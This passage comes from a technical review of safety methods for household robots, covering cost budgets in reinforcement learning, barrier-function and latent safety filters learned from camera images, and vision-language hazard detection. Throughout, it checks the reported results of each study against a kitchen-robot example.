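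Zhang and colleagues compared their model with one trained only for reward and with one that subtracts a fixed penalty for violations. The table gives the success rate, followed by the average cost per run:

| Task | Reward only | Fixed penalty | Cost budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2%, 12.4 | 75.0%, 4.8 | 86.5%, 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2%, 7.1 | 91.8%, 7.5 | 92.8%, 0.4 |
| Find and pick up | 60.5%, 43.4 | 45.0%, 18.2 | 63.7%, 8.1 |

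The budget reduced the total cost by 84% compared with training for reward only, and the robot got slightly better at its tasks. It also eliminated the worst runs, those with a cost above 10, though it is unclear from the comparison which tasks those runs were on.

It is less clear whether the policy keeps to its budget. Zhang and colleagues set the budget at 20% of the cost that the reward-only model settled at in training. For finding objects, that cost was 11.6, so the budget was about 2.3, and the policy's test result of 1.9 is within it. The cost rose to 3.1 when the researchers changed the colours of walls, floors and other surfaces, to 2.5 when they changed the lighting, to 3.0 when they changed the materials of objects, and to 3.2 when they changed everything at once. All four results exceed the budget but are far below the reward-only model's 12.4.

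For the task of finding and picking up, one table gives the policy's average cost as 8.1 and another gives it as 9.0. If the reward-only model's cost in training was close to its 43.4 in testing, the budget was about 8.7, and the policy meets it only by the first figure.

When the budget is set as a share of another robot's cost, the more careless that robot is, the more violations the budget permits. Such a budget gives researchers a convenient target for comparing methods, but someone who has to approve a robot for a home needs one based on an acceptable rate of injury.

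The total cost can also fall while one kind of harm increases. The formal definition allows a separate budget for each kind of event, but the training rule adds all five costs together and applies a single multiplier. In a breakdown by event, the total fell from 12.0 for the reward-only model to 1.8, while the cost for dangerous equipment rose from 0.020 to 0.065. If this test used about 200 runs, as the main one did, that is a rise from 4 violations to 13, too few to establish a trend. But a single multiplier would hardly change in response to such a rise, because bumps in corners and blind spots make up more than 90% of the total.

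The researchers also ran a picking-up policy on a real two-armed robot and reported that it avoided obstacles much as it had in simulation, but they gave no collision counts. They list the reliance on simulation and the uniform binary cost among the study's limitations. They think severity depends too much on context to set a general baseline, since broken glassware in a laboratory is worse than a dropped cup at home. They suggest severity weights and limits on conditional value at risk as next steps.

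### Two successors

SafeVLA's robot learned from the collisions it caused in a simulator. *SafeDojo* (2026) replaces the simulator with a learned video model, which predicts what the camera would see after a given series of actions. A second network estimates the probability of touching an obstacle at each step. The cost of a run is the average of these probabilities over its 16 riskiest steps, and the budget is 0.2.

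Averaging over only the 16 riskiest steps keeps the safe steps in a long run from diluting a dangerous moment. But a robot that is certain to hit the obstacle for three steps, with no risk at any other time, has a cost of 3/16, or 0.19. It could do this on every run without exceeding the budget. The cost also counts only contact with obstacles, not how hard the arm hits them.

*SafeDojo* reports that its method completed tabletop tasks without a collision 8.25 percentage points more often than the strongest of six alternatives when obstacles were near the target object. When obstacles were farther away along the arm's path, an arrangement not used in training, the method was only competitive with the best alternative that learns without a predictive model. All the collision examples came from simulation. For the real arm, the researchers added 50 collision-free demonstrations per task, so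 they did not have to damage anything to train it.

Tayal and Nambi object to the budget itself because a penalty that applies everywhere makes the robot overly cautious even where it is safe, and doesn't show whether the robot can avoid a violation from its current state. Their method trains a second network to predict whether it can. Where that network classifies the robot as safe, the policy learns only from reward, and elsewhere it learns only to get back to safety. The method keeps a cost budget, but only to control how strongly the policy learns in the unsafe states.

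To supply the costs, an image-and-language model scores each camera frame on several questions. For two of the simulated environments, the weights are:

| Question | Weight |
|---|---|
| How close is the nearest obstacle? | 5 |
| Is the robot in contact with an obstacle? | 5 |
| Is it moving towards one? | 4 |
| How much room is there to manoeuvre? | 3 |
| How much of the obstacle is hidden? | 2 |

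The researchers set these weights by hand. Coming very close to something counts as much as touching it, and a person counts as much as a chair. The robot gets a warning from the scores before it collides, which is useful in training, but the scores don't measure how badly anyone would be hurt.

The method had a lower average cost than SafeVLA in all five simulated environments, for example 5.5 instead of 9.0 for finding and picking up objects, and 3.5 instead of 13.4 for an arm reaching past a cylinder. Tayal and Nambi report an average reduction of 57%, but the improvement in their printed results is somewhat smaller: the five reductions average 47%, and the summed costs fall by 55%. They also report zero cost in one environment where their table shows 1.3.

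They also tested replacing the graded scores with a binary collision signal. For a small wheeled robot, the binary signal reduced the average cost from 6.9 to 2.8, but the share of runs that reached the goal without a violation fell from 54% to 31%. The arm showed the same pattern. In the two household tasks, the graded scores gave the lower cost, though the binary signal succeeded more often in the find-and-pick-up task. A finer cost may therefore mainly let the robot get more work done close to obstacles, without necessarily making it safer.

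Tayal and Nambi count a run as a success only if it had no violation. SafeVLA succeeds in 59% of searches by this standard, while Zhang and colleagues report that it completes 86.5% when violations are ignored. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), a newer benchmark, focuses on this gap between success and safety. The stricter rate is more informative for somebody choosing a robot than the completion rate or the mean cost, provided the list of violations covers the harms that matter.

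### The case for a budget

Despite these weaknesses, a cost budget can be used where the alternatives cannot. It needs no equations of motion and works directly on camera images, so engineers can apply it to large learned policies for which nobody can compute a safe set. It is also useful when no safe set exists. If a running child can always reach the hot pan, no filter can guarantee zero burns, but engineers can still use a budget to favor a robot that causes fewer of them.

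A budget can also account for degrees of harm. A cost can give a broken finger more weight than a brushed sleeve, whereas a filter that counts any contact as failure doesn't distinguish between them. The designer doesn't have to guess how much weight to give harm relative to reward, because the method sets that weight through the multiplier. When Zhang and colleagues tried fixed penalties instead, none of those that met the cost limit achieved as high a success rate.

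Training can make a robot safer even when it fails at its task. Zhang and colleagues gave their robot tasks that it almost never completed. Its average cost was 2.2, compared with 71.7 for the reward-only model, which kept colliding. A filter acts on individual commands and wouldn't train a robot to stop attempting a task it can't work out.

*VLSA* (2025) proposes adding a safety layer to a finished model instead of retraining it. It argues that retraining is expensive and hard to apply to existing models, and that it treats safety as something the robot may trade away. *SafeDojo* counters that filters based on barrier functions need precise geometry and camera calibration, which are impractical in an unfamiliar home. Both objections are fair, and neither rules out combining the two methods.

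### Keeping a filter after training

Kim tested such a combination in a simulated crowd. A disc that can change its velocity instantly had to reach a goal among 10 to 20 moving obstacles. One policy trained with an ordinary navigation reward. The other also lost reward whenever it violated a barrier condition, which is a penalty rather than a budget, but pushes the policy in the same direction. Kim then ran both policies with and without the same safety filter, for 500 episodes in each setting. With 20 obstacles, the results were:

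| Policy | Collisions without filter | Collisions with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 19.4% | 10.8% |
| Barrier-based reward | 15.6% | 9.8% |

The filter alone prevented more collisions than the barrier-based reward alone. With the filter running, the better-trained policy had only five fewer collisions in 500 episodes, which could easily be chance. The collision count doesn't show whether the training made the filter's interventions rarer or gentler, which would matter for a robot carrying oil.

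The filter did not eliminate collisions, even though the robot could stop instantly. Kim's explanation is that a filter must satisfy a separate condition for each obstacle, and in a dense crowd these can conflict, so that no allowed velocity satisfies them all. The software also updates the command only every 0.1 s, while the theory assumes continuous updates.

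## Learning the unsafe states from camera images

Unlike a cost budget, a safety filter checks every action, but in the filters described so far, someone had to write the failure set as a formula. Nobody has such a formula for oil going over the rim. It would require the shape of the oil's surface, which the robot can't measure, and a model of how oil sloshes. But anyone can tell from a photograph of the kitchen floor whether oil has spilled.

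A *latent safety filter* learns the failure set from camera images. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) proposed the method in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* and tested it on toppling blocks and an open bag of candy.

### Building the filter

To keep the kitchen robot from spilling oil, a designer would go through four steps:

1. Train a world model. The robot records camera images along with its actions, and two neural networks learn from the recordings. An *encoder* compresses each image into a list of numbers, the latent state z. A *transition network* predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action.
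2. Label the failures. Someone goes through the images and marks those that show oil outside the pan.
3. Train a classifier. A small network ℓ(z) learns to output a positive number for the unmarked images and a negative one for the marked images. The latent states with ℓ(z) < 0 form the failure set.
4. Run reachability analysis inside the world model. The recursion that produced the robot's braking distance now uses ℓ(z) instead of the gap, and the transition network instead of equations of motion. It gives a value V(z), which is negative where the model predicts a spill whatever the robot does. It also gives a fallback policy, which picks the action with the highest value.

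The last step finds dangerous states that nobody labelled. Just after the arm jerks the pan, for example, the image still shows all the oil inside, but V is already negative if every continuation the model predicts ends in a spill.

In one of the experiments, the latent state has 544 numbers, far too many to compute V on a grid, so Nakamura and colleagues approximate V by trial and error. The robot practises on the world model's predictions instead of on real objects, so it needs no spills beyond those in the recordings. At run time, the filter allows a command only if V is above a threshold in the next latent state the model predicts.

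In theory the threshold is zero, but Nakamura and colleagues used 0.4 in simulation and 0.3 on the real arm to allow for errors. Unlike an extra 20 cm of braking distance, a classifier score of 0.3 has no clear physical meaning. It doesn't correspond to any amount of spilled oil, so the designer has to find a suitable value by testing.

### Comparison with an exact answer

Nobody can calculate the true unsafe set for oil or candy, so Nakamura and colleagues began with a simulated car that has to steer around a round obstacle. Three numbers describe the car's state, so a grid calculation gives the exact unsafe set. The latent filter received only images and the car's heading. It classified 97.6% of states correctly, compared with 98.0% for a learned filter that received the true state. From 250 starting states where the car could avoid the obstacle, the latent filter's fallback succeeded 240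 times and the other filter's succeeded 246 times.

So the method loses little when the images contain everything that matters and the recordings cover the situation well, as the 2,000 random drives did. To test poorer coverage, the researchers removed all right turns from the recordings. The filter then classified states as unsafe whenever only a right turn could avoid the obstacle.

That error makes the robot too cautious, but a gap in the recordings can also make it miss a danger. If a kitchen robot has only driven on dry tiles, its world model will probably predict normal braking on oily ones.

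### Blocks and candy

In the next simulation, an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch, push and tilt the red blocks as long as neither fell over, so a rule about distance or contact would have ruled out the task. In one recording, the classifier detected a failure only at step 28, the last, when the red blocks were lying on the table. V had already turned negative at step 14, when they began to tip.

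Training had penalized the arm's task policy for knocking blocks over. Nakamura and colleagues ran the policy 50 times without a filter, with their latent filter, and with a cost-based filter that used the same world model. The cost-based filter refuses actions whose estimated risk of a violation exceeds a chosen threshold.

| Method | Lifted, no block fell | Red block fell | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
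| Penalty in training, no filter | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Cost-based filter, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Cost-based filter, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The latent filter and the stricter cost-based filter differed by only one run in how often a block fell. But the cost-based filter, with its lower threshold, stopped the robot from doing almost anything. With the latent filter, the robot finished the task every time, although a block fell in one run out of five.

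For the candy test, a real Franka arm had to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. The world model was trained on 1,300 recordings. In 1,000 of them the arm moved at random, in 150 it lifted the bag without spilling, and in 150 it spilled candy. The researchers marked the spills by hand. The filter then ran on top of a task policy that had been trained to grasp the bag badly. In its training demonstrations, people had lifted the bag by the closed end, after sealing the opening on the inside so that nothing could fall out.

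This policy spilled in 73.4% of 15 runs without the filter and 26.4% with it. Nakamura and colleagues call this a 63.6% decrease. The printed rates give 64.0%, but 63.6% is correct if the counts were 11 and 4 runs, in which case the rates should be 73.3% and 26.7%. The spills were also smaller with the filter. The unfiltered policy often spilled about 85% of the bag, whereas three of the four spills with the filter were a single Skittle and the fourth was 24% of the bag. The same filter did not impede a well-trained policy.

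The filter also worked on Skittles bags of other colours and on a table covered with black cloth. It failed on bags of Classic and Peanut M&M's, which are stiffer and have different contents. With the Classic bag, it began to intervene before the spill but couldn't prevent it. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder recognised the M&M's bags as similar to the Skittles bags, but the transition network had never learned how a stiffer bag moves. A kitchen robot may therefore be less safe with a new pan that looks like the old one than with one that looks unfamiliar.

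### What the assurance refers to

Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect solution to the recursion would guarantee only that the robot avoids failure "in its representation of the world". In practice they claim no formal assurance, because the world model, the classifier and the computed value can each be wrong, and nobody has worked out how the errors combine.

The guarantee for an ordinary filter had four premises, and each has a learned counterpart here. The transition network has to predict correctly, the encoder has to keep the information that matters, the robot has to start in a state that is actually safe, and the learned fallback has to work. In addition, the classifier has to identify the failure set correctly. An engineer can measure a brake's deceleration and compare it with the figure in the motion model, but no single number in a latent state can be checked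 that way.

The method also needs recordings of failures, since a world model cannot predict an outcome unlike anything in its data. Recording failures is acceptable with Skittles, but to record burns the designer would need a stand-in for the person.

### Dangers the camera does not show

Some dangers do not appear in the camera image. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, studied this with a Franka arm that held a pan of wax on a hotplate. (This is a different Kim from the one who tested barrier functions.) The robot had to lift the pan before the wax went above 72 °C. The researchers trained one filter on colour images alone and another on colour and thermal images together. The thermal camera supplied the failure labels for both.

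The robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials with the filter that used both cameras, but failed to lift it in 85% of trials with the colour-only filter. Twenty trials is a small sample, so the 95% confidence interval for the two-camera filter's success rate extends down to 80%.

Kim and colleagues call this an *estimation gap*, meaning that whether the robot is currently violating the constraint can't be determined from the observations. The labels were correct, but the input lacked the information needed to reproduce them.

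A designer can look for such a gap before building the filter by measuring the *mutual information* between the images X and the safety label Y:

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the image, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty after seeing it. Dividing I by H(Y) gives the share of the initial uncertainty that the image removes, from 0 to 1.

Ordinary accuracy can hide the problem. If the wax is too hot in one image out of ten, a classifier that always answers "safe" is right 90% of the time, but its answer doesn't depend on the image, so the mutual information is zero. For the wax, the results were:

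| Input | Share of uncertainty removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.221 | 87.0% |
| Thermal | 0.801 | 96.9% |
| Both | 0.853 | 97.9% |

An accuracy of 87% might have persuaded a designer to rely on the colour camera, but 0.221 is a clear warning against it. The 0.221 is a lower bound, because Kim and colleagues estimate it with a simple classifier on the encoder's output, and a better classifier might extract more. The calculation also needs correct labels, so somebody has to suspect that temperature matters and bring a thermal camera at least once.

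The obvious remedy is to leave the thermal camera on the robot. Kim and colleagues also tried a cheaper one, using the thermal camera only during training. They gave the world model colour images and trained it to predict both colour and thermal images. The resulting filter used only a colour camera at run time and lifted the pan in all 20 trials.

This did not add information to the colour images, and the mutual information stayed low, at 0.15. Kim and colleagues think the filter learned that lifting the pan reduces the danger, but not how to judge how close the danger was. It therefore lifted the pan early and at widely varying temperatures. If the thermal camera's brightness rises linearly with temperature, it lifted the pan at about 67 °C on average, with a standard deviation of 4 °C, compared with 71 °C and 1.5 °C for the filter with both cameras. A kitchen robot with this filter would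 take food off the heat too soon, and because the temperature varies so much, it may sometimes react too late.

### Failures the camera shows too late

In another experiment, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or filled with rice. It counted as a failure if more than five grains were visible outside the bottle. A spill was easy to recognise in the camera images, but they couldn't show beforehand whether the bottle held any rice. A touch sensor on the gripper's finger provided evidence of whether it did.

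Kim and colleagues call this a *prediction gap*, meaning that the robot can detect the failure once it has happened but can't reliably predict it. In 50 trials with a full bottle, they recorded each world model's prediction just before the movement that caused the spill. The colour-only model put the chance of a spill below 20% in over half of the trials, while the model with touch did so only once.

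Mutual information only measures how well an image shows the present, so it doesn't reveal a prediction gap. For the rice, it was 0.962 even with the colour camera alone. The researchers therefore also had the world model predict 16 steps ahead without new images, and compared the predicted safety labels with the real ones. Averaged over all cases, the models with and without touch scored almost the same because most cases were easy, so a designer who looks only at the average could miss the gap. Where the two models disagreed, the one with touch was right about 75% of the time.

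The remedy here was to lower the filter's threshold. Using *conformal calibration*, a statistical method that sets a threshold from recorded failures, the researchers aimed to let through about 12% of the spills. The colour-only filter then had to refuse any movement with a predicted spill risk above 2%, while the filter with touch could allow up to 24%. The results over 50 trials each were:

| Filter | Poured from full bottle | Poured from empty bottle |
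|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 14% | 18% |
| Colour and touch | 14% | 60% |

Both filters let through the same share of spills, but the colour-only filter refused 82% of the harmless pours from an empty bottle, while the other refused 40%. The colour-only filter can't tell a full bottle from an empty one, so it has to treat nearly every bottle as full.

### Harm and the sight of harm

A latent filter avoids whatever its labels describe. When people label the images by eye, the labels describe visible failures, which may differ from harm. Labeling by eye caused no problem in the candy experiment, because the failure was the visible spill itself. In the wax experiment, part of the wax had often visibly melted by the time it was too hot, so a designer without a thermal camera might have used visible melting as the label. The filter would then have learned to prevent visible melting, whatever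 the temperature.

For the kitchen robot, the difference is larger. The camera can't measure how hot the oil is, and a burn may not show on camera until minutes after the pan touches the skin. If oil runs down the far side of the pan, hidden from the camera, the labeller marks the image as safe.

The fallback can make this worse because it searches for the actions the classifier scores highest. If hiding the spill from the camera scores as well as preventing it, training won't favour prevention. An outside measurement of the harm helps with both problems. In the kitchen, this could be a scale under the pan to measure the missing oil, or a temperature probe in a dummy hand. The designer needs these instruments only for labelling. But correct labels won't be enough if the robot's own sensors pick up no sign of the danger, as with the wax.

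### Safe and unsafe situations in one cell

The encoder may discard information about a hazard even when the camera shows it. World models usually learn to predict the next latent state, and an encoder can support accurate predictions without representing a small object in the scene. If the encoder maps a safe and an unsafe situation to the same latent state, a filter that receives only this state has to treat them alike.

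In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measure how large this drawback is. They sort the recorded moves into *cells* of similar latent states and similar actions, because an encoder gives almost every image a slightly different latent state and exact matches are rare. The *overlap* is the share of safe moves whose cell also contains at least one unsafe move.

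Suppose the kitchen robot has recorded 100 moves with the pan, of which 20 spilled oil:

| Cell | Safe moves | Moves that spilled |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 |
| B | 24 | 1 |
| C | 6 | 19 |

Cells B and C both contain spills, so the overlap is (24 + 6)/80, or 37.5%.

Mootz and colleagues prove that a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least this share of the safe moves if it is to accept none of the recorded unsafe ones. To catch every unsafe move, the filter must refuse every cell that contains one, along with all the safe moves in those cells. The share of safe moves lost this way is the overlap. A filter that refuses only these cells loses exactly that share, so the overlap is the minimum.

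The example also shows how strict the requirement is. If the designer accepts the single spill in cell B, the filter has to refuse only cell C, which reduces the share of safe moves it refuses from 37.5% to 7.5%.

Mootz and colleagues used the overlap to compare three ways of using safety labels to build a latent filter. The first is to train a classifier on top of a finished world model, as in the candy experiment. The second is to use the labels to help train the world model itself. The third is to leave the world model alone and use the labels to train a separate encoder for the filter only.

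The test was a simulated maze in which a ball had to reach a goal without touching the walls or a block. The block sat in a different place in each run and appeared only in the camera images. The researchers calibrated all three filters to accept about 2% of unsafe actions:

| Where the labels enter | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Unsafe actions accepted | Unsafe because of the block, accepted | Goals reached |
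|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on finished world model | 96–97% | 30% | 1.8% | 15% | 39% |
| Training of the world model | 94–96% | 32% | 2.1% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 2.1% | 3% | 72% |

The separate encoder did best on almost every measure. With its filter, the ball reached as many goals as with no filter, while the share of runs that ended in a collision fell from 48% to 7%. The other two filters lowered that share further, to 4% and 1%, but mainly because they kept stopping the ball.

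All three filters stayed close to the 2% target, although two of them hardly reacted to the block. To confirm this, Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, which made the same push safe in one and unsafe in the other. The filter on the finished world model never distinguished the two scenes in a pair. It still met its target because most unsafe actions involved the walls, but it accepted 15% of those that were dangerous only because of the block. A kitchen robot's filter could likewise meet an overall accident target and still miss most accidents of a rare kind, such as those involving a child.

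The overlap is a diagnostic and does not predict what a deployed filter will do. Real filters use the latent state itself rather than the cell, or group of latent states, that contains it, which is why the filter on the finished world model refused 30% of safe actions rather than 96%. The overlap also depends on the size of the cells. Doubling their number lowered it to about 85% for the finished world model and 37% for the separate encoder. The results come from one simulated maze and one world model.

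A separate encoder would have helped with the block because it can recover information that the world model's encoder discards. But it cannot recover what the camera never recorded, so it could not have made up for the missing thermal camera above the wax.

An earlier paper that shares two of its authors, *Latent Safety Filters* (2026), examines when a proof about the latent state also holds for the real system. If the information the encoder discards fades by itself, like ripples in the oil, the proof can carry over with an added margin. If that information can grow without limit and not affect the encoder's output, no proof is possible, and no monitor that relies on that output can detect the problem. In experiments with a cart on a track, 59 of 60 learned encoders kept the cart on the track, but the accuracy of their latent predictions did not indicate which ones had a useful bound. None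 of 29 encoders with ordinary training had one, compared with 29 of 30 that were also trained to predict a safety value. Good performance and accurate predictions are therefore not evidence that a safety proof applies.

### Treating the unfamiliar as unsafe

World models can also make wrong predictions where they lack data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example in which a model's training data never showed a simulated car entering a certain forbidden area. The model predicted that if the car drove in, it would reappear in a safe place outside. A filter that relies on this prediction lets the car proceed.

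Seo and colleagues add unfamiliar situations to the failure set. They train five or ten extra networks to predict the next latent state. Where the recordings are plentiful, the networks agree, and where data is missing, their predictions tend to differ. The disagreement u becomes part of the safety margin:

min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

Here ε is the highest disagreement that the designer tolerates and κ is a positive scaling factor. The margin is negative if the classifier detects a failure or if the networks disagree by more than ε, and the reachability analysis then steers the robot away from both. The check has to consider the action as well as the state, because a wrong prediction is often a latent state that looks familiar, as when the car reappeared in a safe place.

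In simulation, an arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. Over 1,000 starting positions, the results were:

| Filter | Failures | Unfinished | Commands replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent filter | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Latent filter, avoids missing data | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| Latent filter, avoids missing data and randomness | 18% | 28% | 51% |

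The last row uses a measure that doesn't separate lack of data from randomness in the task. Blocks wobble unpredictably however many recordings there are, so a filter that avoids all unpredictability leaves more than a quarter of the robot's tasks unfinished. Measuring only the lack of data gives nearly as few failures and far fewer unfinished tasks, but the filter still replaces five times as many commands as the plain latent filter.

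Seo and colleagues tested the filters on a real arm playing Jenga by replaying 50 recorded command sequences that had toppled the tower. The tower fell again in 82% of the replays with the plain latent filter and in 8% with the new one. The training data included only 90 collapses, and a tower can fall in many more ways than that, so it makes sense that avoiding unfamiliar movements helped so much.

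If even the fallback's action leads to high disagreement, the robot stops and waits for a person, which helps only where stopping is safe.

Seo and colleagues point out that predictions can be wrong even in familiar situations. Their statistical assurance covers only how often the filter mistakes familiar movements for unfamiliar ones, not the filter as a whole.

*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) reports a case where the method fails. A world model was trained for a simulated car, and then a slippery zone was added in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The extra networks had all learned from the same recordings, so they made the same wrong prediction, and their disagreement stayed below the threshold until the car hit the obstacle. A thin film of oil on kitchen tiles may look just like a clean floor and likewise produce no disagreement among the networks.

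In a more complex simulation, the filter from Seo and colleagues was too cautious instead. An arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase, while Cao and Bansal deliberately made the world model less accurate, for instance by delaying its images. The filter had the fewest failures of all those tested, but it classified so many states as unfamiliar that the arm often stalled.

Cao and Bansal's own filter compares each predicted latent state with the one the encoder infers from the next image, and becomes more conservative when the two differ. The filter therefore reacts to the slippery zone only after the car has entered it.

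## Taking safety constraints from language and demonstrations

A latent filter learns its failure set before the robot starts work, just as a designer must write a fixed obstacle predicate beforehand. But many household hazards depend on the situation. A kitchen robot may drive over the tiles by the sink only when they are dry, and it may cross a rug only when no child is playing there. It can carry coffee over a bare desk, but carrying it over an open laptop risks damaging the laptop. A designer could write a rule for each of these cases, but listing every such hazard is infeasible.

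Some filters take context into account. Tsai and colleagues describe one that restricted a robot arm's movements differently depending on whether the arm carried a dry sponge or a cup of water. The same approach stopped the arm from putting a metal cup in a microwave or a spray can on a stove. The rules for such a filter can come from a model that analyzes the scene, from the user, or from safe demonstrations of the task.

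### From a camera image to a forbidden area

Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, present a system called CORE, which works out safety rules while a robot drives through an unfamiliar building. The designer supplies only general guidelines, such as following the social norms of pedestrians. CORE then goes through four steps:

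1. A *vision-language model*, a neural network that takes images and text and answers in text, looks at the camera image. It lists safe and unsafe regions, each made up of an object type and one of four operators.
2. A second network finds the pixels that belong to each object, and the software turns them into regions of the image.
3. A depth camera places these regions on a floor map with 20 cm squares.
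4. A control barrier function keeps the robot inside the safe part of the map.

The operators work as follows:

| Example | Meaning | Pixels marked |
|---|---|---|
| ON(floor) | A surface to drive on or avoid | The surface |
| NEAR(table) | An object the robot could hit | The object |
| AROUND(wet floor sign) | Danger in the vicinity | The object and a border around it |
| BETWEEN(cone) | Objects that close off an area | The smallest convex shape containing them |

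The map counts how often the camera has marked points in each square as safe or unsafe, and estimates

P(safe) = n_safe / (n_safe + n_unsafe)

The robot may enter if this value is at least 0.5. A square with six safe and four unsafe observations therefore stays open. The formula also gives old observations the same weight as new ones. If oil spills on tiles that the camera has already marked as safe many times, the robot may still enter them until the unsafe observations outnumber the safe ones.

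The barrier function h is the distance to the edge of the safe area, and its gain is 0.25 per second, so a robot 1 m from the edge may approach it at no more than 0.25 m/s.

### Recognising a region before entering it

A barrier function works only if the robot starts in the safe set, but here the set changes as the robot drives. Ravichandran and colleagues therefore assume that an update never marks the robot's current position as unsafe. For this assumption to hold, CORE has to recognise every unsafe region before the robot enters it.

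The robot has little time to add safety constraints to its map. The vision-language model takes 4.4 seconds on average, and placing the regions it identifies on the map takes another 0.75 seconds. The software discards observations closer than 3 m, because nearby objects block the view, and those beyond 7 m, because the depth estimates are poor. At its top speed of 0.35 m/s, the robot crosses the remaining 4 m in about 11 seconds.

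The researchers calculate that this leaves time for three looks at a hazard. The model named the unsafe regions correctly on 85% of 100 test images, but they assume 75% to be cautious. If the looks are independent, the probability that the robot misses a hazard three times in a row is 0.25³, or 1.6%. With these figures, their theorem guarantees that the robot stays out of unsafe areas on at least 90% of its journeys.

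The independence assumption is doubtful, because a model that overlooks a sign in one image will often overlook it in the next. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that if the misses all occur in the same settings, the guarantee drops to 75%. They also assume a delay of about 3 seconds per look. The measured delays leave time for only two looks, and the chance of missing both is about 6%.

At 1 m/s, the kitchen robot would cross the 4 m before the model finished its first answer. A smaller model took 2.2 seconds but correctly identified only 67% of unsafe regions. Another model took 26.6 seconds, long enough for even the slow robot to travel 9 m.

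### What CORE prevented

The researchers tested CORE in a simulated warehouse, hospital and residential street. In half of the tasks, the robot's controller steered it towards a hazard, such as a row of cones, a working forklift or a wet floor sign. In the other half, it took a safe route, for example down a narrow aisle, and the filter was supposed to let it pass. The researchers ran each of the 12 tasks five times:

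| Filter | Unsafe tasks prevented | Safe tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle avoidance only | 0 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Rules written before the start | 5 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| CORE | 28 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Correct rules supplied by the researchers | 29 of 30 | 30 of 30 |

The second filter used rules that a language model wrote without seeing the scene, so they could only be general, such as avoiding hazard signs. The comparison is therefore good evidence that looking at the scene matters. It is weaker evidence for the 90% guarantee, because 28 successes in 30 trials are also compatible with a true rate below 80%. On a real four-legged robot in a laboratory, CORE prevented 13 of 15 unsafe tasks and allowed 13 of 15 safe ones.

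None of the failures, in simulation or on the real robot, came from the barrier function, which enforces a wrong rule as reliably as a correct one. In one hospital trial, the vision-language model listed the floor, a table and a rubbish bin but missed a wet floor sign that was plainly visible in the image. It marked the floor as safe, and the barrier function enforced that rule, which let the robot drive into the area around the sign.

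The enforcement was also fairly easy here, because the motion model lets the robot stop instantly. At 0.35 m/s, that is a reasonable approximation.

### How well models recognise hazards

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents ASIMOV-2.0, a Google DeepMind benchmark that tests the step where CORE is weakest. AI models turned reports of injuries treated in about 100 US emergency departments into 319 written scenarios and 287 short videos. The benchmark also includes 164 images, each paired with a rule about the robot's limits, such as a maximum payload. Human raters supplied the correct answers.

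In September 2025, the three leading models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, picked the most likely injury from four choices in an average of 92% of the written scenarios. The best models did worse at judging how a proposed action would change the risk, getting 74% right. Claude Opus 4.1 was 27 percentage points less accurate at recognising risks in videos than in text, and GPT-5 was 40 points less accurate. Newer models probably do better, but a robot needs a quick answer, and the smaller, faster models generally scored lower than the large ones.

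In the benchmark, models must also identify the last moment when a humanoid robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.75 seconds on average. In that time the kitchen robot travels 75 cm, more than twice its stopping distance.

Models had the most trouble applying a robot's limits to a picture. When Jindal and colleagues asked them to point to objects that the robot could handle safely, the models pointed to a forbidden object in 39% to 75% of cases. Longer reasoning generally helped, and so did training. The researchers' own model, trained on just 200 labelled examples, had a lower violation rate than any of the others. Some rules concern temperature, which the models have to infer from signs such as steam or frost, and a hot, dry pan shows neither.

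These scores don't carry over directly to a safety filter. A multiple-choice question indicates that there is an injury to look for, while a robot has to detect the hazard without a prompt and locate it on the map. The earlier version of the benchmark, in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), tests sensitivity to context by having a language model add a sentence to a scene so that the correct answer flips. For example, carrying a pan past an empty chair becomes dangerous if a toddler is hiding behind the chair.

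More recent benchmarks focus on homes. *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026) tests whether models detect a robot's unsafe actions in videos made with physical simulation and video generation. It draws on the same kind of hospital reports and covers six areas of the home, excluding the kitchen. *TSHA* (2026) relies mainly on real-world data and argues that its scenes are closer to everyday homes than simulated ones, and harder for current models.

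### Rules and images from the user

The user often knows things that no image shows, for instance that the rug is a play area even while the child is at school. Ravichandran and colleagues describe earlier systems in which a person gives the rule in words, such as "stay away from the kitchen". These systems convert the instruction into a map of forbidden areas, and some then enforce it with reachability analysis. The system doesn't have to discover the hazard, but the user has to think of it and describe it in terms of what is in the building.

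*AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) extends the latent safety filter by letting the user supply a picture of the situation to avoid. The encoder turns the picture into a latent state z_c, and the failure set consists of all latent states that are similar enough to z_c. Training treats random images from the robot's recordings as situations to avoid, which produces a single value function V(z; z_c) that works for many failure sets.

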